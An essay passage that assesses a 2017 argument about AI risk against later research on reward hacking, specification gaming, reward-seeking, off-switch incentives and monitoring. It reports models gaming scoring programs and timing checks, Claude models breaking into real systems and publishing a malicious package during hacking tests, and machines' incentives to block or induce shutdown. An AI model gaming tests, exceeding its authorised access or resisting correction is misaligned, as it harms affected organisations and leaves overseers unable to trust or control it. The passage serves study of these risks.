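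Many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates one should rule out the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its chance, for an expected utility of 3/12 instead of 1/9. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices.

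An important exception is nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which would tempt most expected utility maximisers, whatever their goals. It might not tempt them if their prospects were already very good or if the attempt required very large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

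This supports Graves's argument more than it weakens it, because he is worried about a machine far stronger than everyone else. But the argument depends heavily on that difference in strength. Someone who expects many AI systems of similar ability, none able to overpower the rest, has much less reason to accept it.

### Are today's models maximisers?

Tarsney assumes that the agent is an expected utility maximiser, and the strawberry example rests on the same assumption. Developers build today's language models by adjusting a large network until its outputs score well in training, without writing a utility function into the finished model. The network might have learned to search for plans that serve some goal, or it might have learned a jumble of habits. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines when a trained system is itself an optimiser and what its objective would then be. Graves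 had allowed for something like this, warning that a word such as "goal" might not even apply to the way AI systems think.

The mathematics of the strawberry example is correct for maximisers, but whether future machines will resemble maximisers is an empirical question. In an informal test, Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm, which added values that the instruction had left out.

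Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a broader objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book rather than Graves's article. They argue that a theory is effectively unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines and none about earlier systems. Millions of people, they say, use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Someone could insist that the AI is only pretending to be nice, but they reply that one could equally say that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everybody.

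One reader replied that a logical argument about future systems doesn't fail just because nobody has seen the behaviour yet. Another thought the dispute about "alien" motives was irrelevant, since a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous just because their preferences differed from everyone else's.

The complaint applies to part of Graves's case, because nobody can safely test what a machine would do once people could no longer stop it. But he also makes claims about how goals go wrong and what systems do to pursue them, and researchers can check those claims on weaker machines. Barnett and colleagues themselves consider risks with direct precedents in existing systems the most plausible.

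### Reckless, but not rebellious

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and according to Anthropic's first report in July, they didn't prescribe a method.

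Anthropic blames two faults. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in that incident after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

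These incidents are good evidence for the premise that people leave important things out of a machine's goals. They are also a little like the strawberry example, because the task had a natural end but the models pursued it by drastic means whose side effects the instructions hadn't mentioned. The incidents make Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o less reassuring too. Claude Mythos 5 recognised at one point that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided the internet was probably simulated and carried on. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for price-fixing after calling it unethical.

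But the models didn't behave much like maximisers. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A maximiser wouldn't drop a rule because a few steps had passed. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it is already doing.

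There is only slight evidence for the premise that machines will acquire resources. Mythos 5 did look for money to get a phone number, which it needed to open an account. When that failed, it found a free way to open one. This fits the idea that resources are useful for almost any task, but the model sought money for a specific purpose, and Anthropic reports no general drive to accumulate money or computing power.

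The incidents also don't show whether competition pushes companies to hand over control, since they happened in safety tests. They can't show how a machine would treat people too weak to bargain with it or stop it, either. When Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software repository, for example, the repository removed the package within an hour.

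## Could we teach the machine what we want, or correct it later?

Graves calls writing out human values for a machine by hand "a non-starter", because what people want is complicated and depends on the situation. Torres gives the example of telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. The passenger might arrive covered in vomit, and in legal trouble if the car had run anyone over. The programmer can add rules about speed and pedestrians, but there will always be something else to add.

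Writing programs that recognise cats once posed a similar difficulty. Soares (2017) points out in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that it is hopeless to describe by hand what a cat looks like, but not too hard to build a program that learns it from examples. Graves wants machines to learn values in the same way, an approach called value learning.

One way to teach a machine what we want is reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. For a chatbot, people compare answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. In programming or mathematics, a computer can often check the answer directly. Graves sees two serious problems with raising a very capable machine this way, much as parents raise a child.

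### The reward button

Suppose the trainer presses a button whenever the machine does well, as a dog owner gives a treat. The trainer hopes the machine will come to want the trainer to be satisfied. But the machine's design only makes it collect button presses, and a sufficiently capable machine could collect more by taking the button.

As in the strawberry example, a machine's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence that it would behave well if it were stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns 100 rewards, while trying to seize the button earns 10,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trying to seize the button then has the higher expected reward once the chance of success is above 1%. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance will keep working, and its trainers won't find out what it would do with better odds. Graves says that someone would have to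 specify formally how a satisfied trainer differs from a pressed button, and that in 2017 nobody knew how to do this even in principle.

No AI system has taken control of its own training, but many have learned to cheat by getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. This is called reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples from OpenAI's o3. When METR asked for a fast program to do a calculation, o3 wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to take almost no time.

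o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by misbehaving. A customer service agent, for example, could send its rating link mainly to friendly customers, and a sales assistant could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The cheating rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the rise may reflect greater competence, because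 some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that such cheating is a structural consequence of having capable models optimise a stand-in for what people want. That may be too strong, since the choice of model seems to matter more than it should if the cause were purely structural. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, the researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn to cheat. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another, whereas the GPT-OSS models do so much more readily.

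### Is reward the goal, or only the teacher?

Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking Thorstad criticises, thinks the button story misdescribes training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and doesn't become what the agent primarily values. If a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of it that recognise rubbish, seek it out and put it away. The robot may end up caring about rubbish and have no interest in a button it has never pressed.

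On the other hand, when the grader (the person or program that assigns the reward) makes a mistake, a system that works out what earns reward and does that will score higher than one that tries to do the job. Training should therefore tend to favour the first kind of system, though only experiments can show how strongly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took copies of o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on invented articles and textbooks. In the first version's texts, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. In the second version's texts, these preferences are swapped. As a made-up example, if the first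 version wrote compact loops 70% of the time and the second 30%, the 40-point gap would measure how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's.

The gap tended to grow during training. It stayed fairly close to zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test of this, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a separate example, a copy of the model from late in training answered 4 when the prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

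This counts against the strong form of Turner's claim, at least for o3 before safety training. It doesn't show that o3 pursues reward for its own sake, because a model might seek high scores from the grader to protect some other goal, and the method can't distinguish these motives. Some cheating may also be the kind of groove Turner describes. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can learn to always skip difficult software tests without reasoning about reward.

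Safety training may remove the tendency or only hide it. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, models that had already been through safety training reasoned more about reward after further capabilities training, but this is a single experiment.

### The cartoon cat

Graves's second problem is that examples can't determine which rule the trainer has in mind. A program trained on photographs of cats will confidently recognise a cat in a new photograph. But the trainer may or may not count cartoon cats as cats, and more photographs won't show which, because both meanings give the same answer for every photograph. Graves thinks trainers would need superhuman foresight to anticipate every such case.

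Højmark and colleagues mention two well-known examples. A game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Their own results with o3 look like a more worrying example. "Do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" call for different behaviour only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases training rewards the second. Adding examples makes this worse if the new ones contain the same mistakes.

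Graves asks too much of the trainers, though. They don't need to foresee every ambiguous case if the machine can notice one and ask about it. A current language model could easily ask whether cartoons count, for example. This works as long as the machine is trying to find out what the trainer meant.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

In 2017 Graves assumed that someone would have to turn common sense into code. People now give language models instructions in plain English, and the models usually do what the person meant. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He separates producing a usable account of what people value from getting a machine to pursue it. He thinks that MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 went a long way towards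 solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as good as an average person's.

Barnett takes some of his evidence from Soares's 2017 talk, which uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at such a task.

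Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting it to prefer those things. A footnote to Soares's talk supports Yudkowsky's account of the history. It warns that a system may learn a great deal about human language and use this knowledge to pursue its objective, without that objective changing.

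The footnote also explains why goals are harder to correct than beliefs. A system with a false belief tends to do worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to correct the belief. It has no such reason to correct a wrong goal, because it can do very well by its own standards while pursuing that goal.

Barnett accepts that getting a machine to care about human values is a separate difficulty. The remaining dispute is how much a good account of those values helps with it. One participant in the discussion compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a random stranger for moral advice, which also takes very little code and solves nothing. Another answered that the stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the machine's own thinking. That is an advantage, but a model that judges outcomes is also another grader whose mistakes a system in training may learn to exploit.

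In his 2024 article in Skeptic, Shermer quotes a related objection from Pinker, who finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". METR's results suggest that an AI can act against what users want without misunderstanding them. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to take the answer from the scoring system fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On a different task, METR tried several ways of telling o3 not to cheat, with 20 runs for each. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

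That task may be an extreme case. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions substantially reduced cheating in their tests but did not eliminate it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises well, as a person's would. He seems to be mostly right about ordinary use, since even o3 apparently cheated in fewer than 1% of runs on METR's larger set of tasks. Failures are most common when a high score conflicts with the user's wishes, and developers rely on scores to make models more capable.

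### Would there be time to switch it off?

If teaching fails, people might still correct the machine later. Shermer thinks there is "time enough to see it coming", and compares the danger to a sharp bend with road signs before it. In his 2017 column, he quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Shermer also mentioned the "big red button", a concept that Google's DeepMind had developed for this purpose.

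Torres replies that AI systems, unlike cars, can create better versions of their own kind, so steady progress in other technologies is a poor guide to progress in AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic supports this, but it doesn't show that progress will become too fast for anyone to react.

Soares explains why an off-switch is harder to design than it sounds, at least for a machine that maximises a score. If the score depends on filling a cauldron, being switched off lowers it, so the machine has a reason to prevent that. The designers could give it points for shutting down when someone presses the button. But if shutting down scores more than filling the cauldron, the machine has a reason to make someone press the button, and if it scores less, a reason to stop them. If both score exactly the same, the machine leaves the button alone, but it also has no reason to keep the button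 working and would accept an update that deleted its code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that avoided all of these faults.

Today's models aren't clearly maximisers, and their operators can shut down the computers they run on. But Schmidt's answer also depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

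Testing may not reveal the problem either. Pinker says people would have to be "moronic" to give a machine control of the universe without testing how it works. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards may pass safety tests for that very reason. Correction can also backfire, because if developers punish a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, METR warns, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests that developers use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program, then fix those flaws.

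### Rockets, space probes and strings

Graves draws on three kinds of engineering to explain why late correction might fail.

- In computer security, attackers search for rare flaws that would hardly ever cause trouble by chance. Graves expects a capable machine to find the loopholes in its goals in the same way.
- In rocketry, extreme pressures and temperatures can turn a small defect into a disaster. Greater intelligence might put a similar strain on safety measures designed for weaker machines.
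- Engineers can repair a distant space probe's software only if its antenna and the program that installs repairs still work. People might likewise be unable to repair a superintelligent machine if the fault was in whatever made it accept corrections.

All three comparisons, including the detail about the antenna, are in Soares's talk. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave it at Google, and a transcript was online by April 2017, months before Graves's essay. But Soares says an earlier talk, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, inspired his own. The comparisons may have been in common use at MIRI, so Graves didn't necessarily take them from Soares.

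The comparison with computer security has held up best, since o3 found and used the kind of loophole that Graves describes. The space probe is a poor match for today's models, which developers can retrain or withdraw, but it would fit a machine that could resist or evade repairs. Soares still makes both points in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), where he uses the analogy with computer security and argues that nobody gets a second try with superintelligence.

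Graves's other argument for starting early is based on technical debt, programmers' term for the later work that a shortcut creates. His example is the programming language C, which stores a piece of text, or "string", without recording its length. A carelessly written program can copy a long string into too small a space and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can use this error, called a buffer overflow, to take over a computer. Programmers found these flaws hard to patch, and Graves expects similar trouble for developers who leave alignment until the end.

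However, adding security late is getting easier. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 existing software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. An earlier project of this kind, for an operating system core called seL4, took 20 person-years. Some of the new proofs rule out memory errors in test programs for every input up to a set size.

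This weakens Graves's claim that developers generally can't make a system highly secure afterwards at reasonable cost. It helps less with alignment, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody can define "does what people want" as exactly as programmers can define a memory error.

Graves concedes that people who start early know less about what AGI will look like, but he argues that the problems he lists should arise in many different designs. He was partly right. His worry about rewards also applies to language models, but he wrongly assumed that common sense would have to be written in code. The experiments by METR and by Højmark and colleagues also required capable models, which nobody had in 2017.

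Some of the early problems remain unsolved. Soares thought the most important part of alignment was being able to look inside a system and check whether it had learned the intended goals. Anthropic has a team working on this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

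Developers could in principle wait for better tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so Shermer could fairly cite it as a case of people foreseeing a danger and slowing down. But smaller-scale research is continuing, and in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
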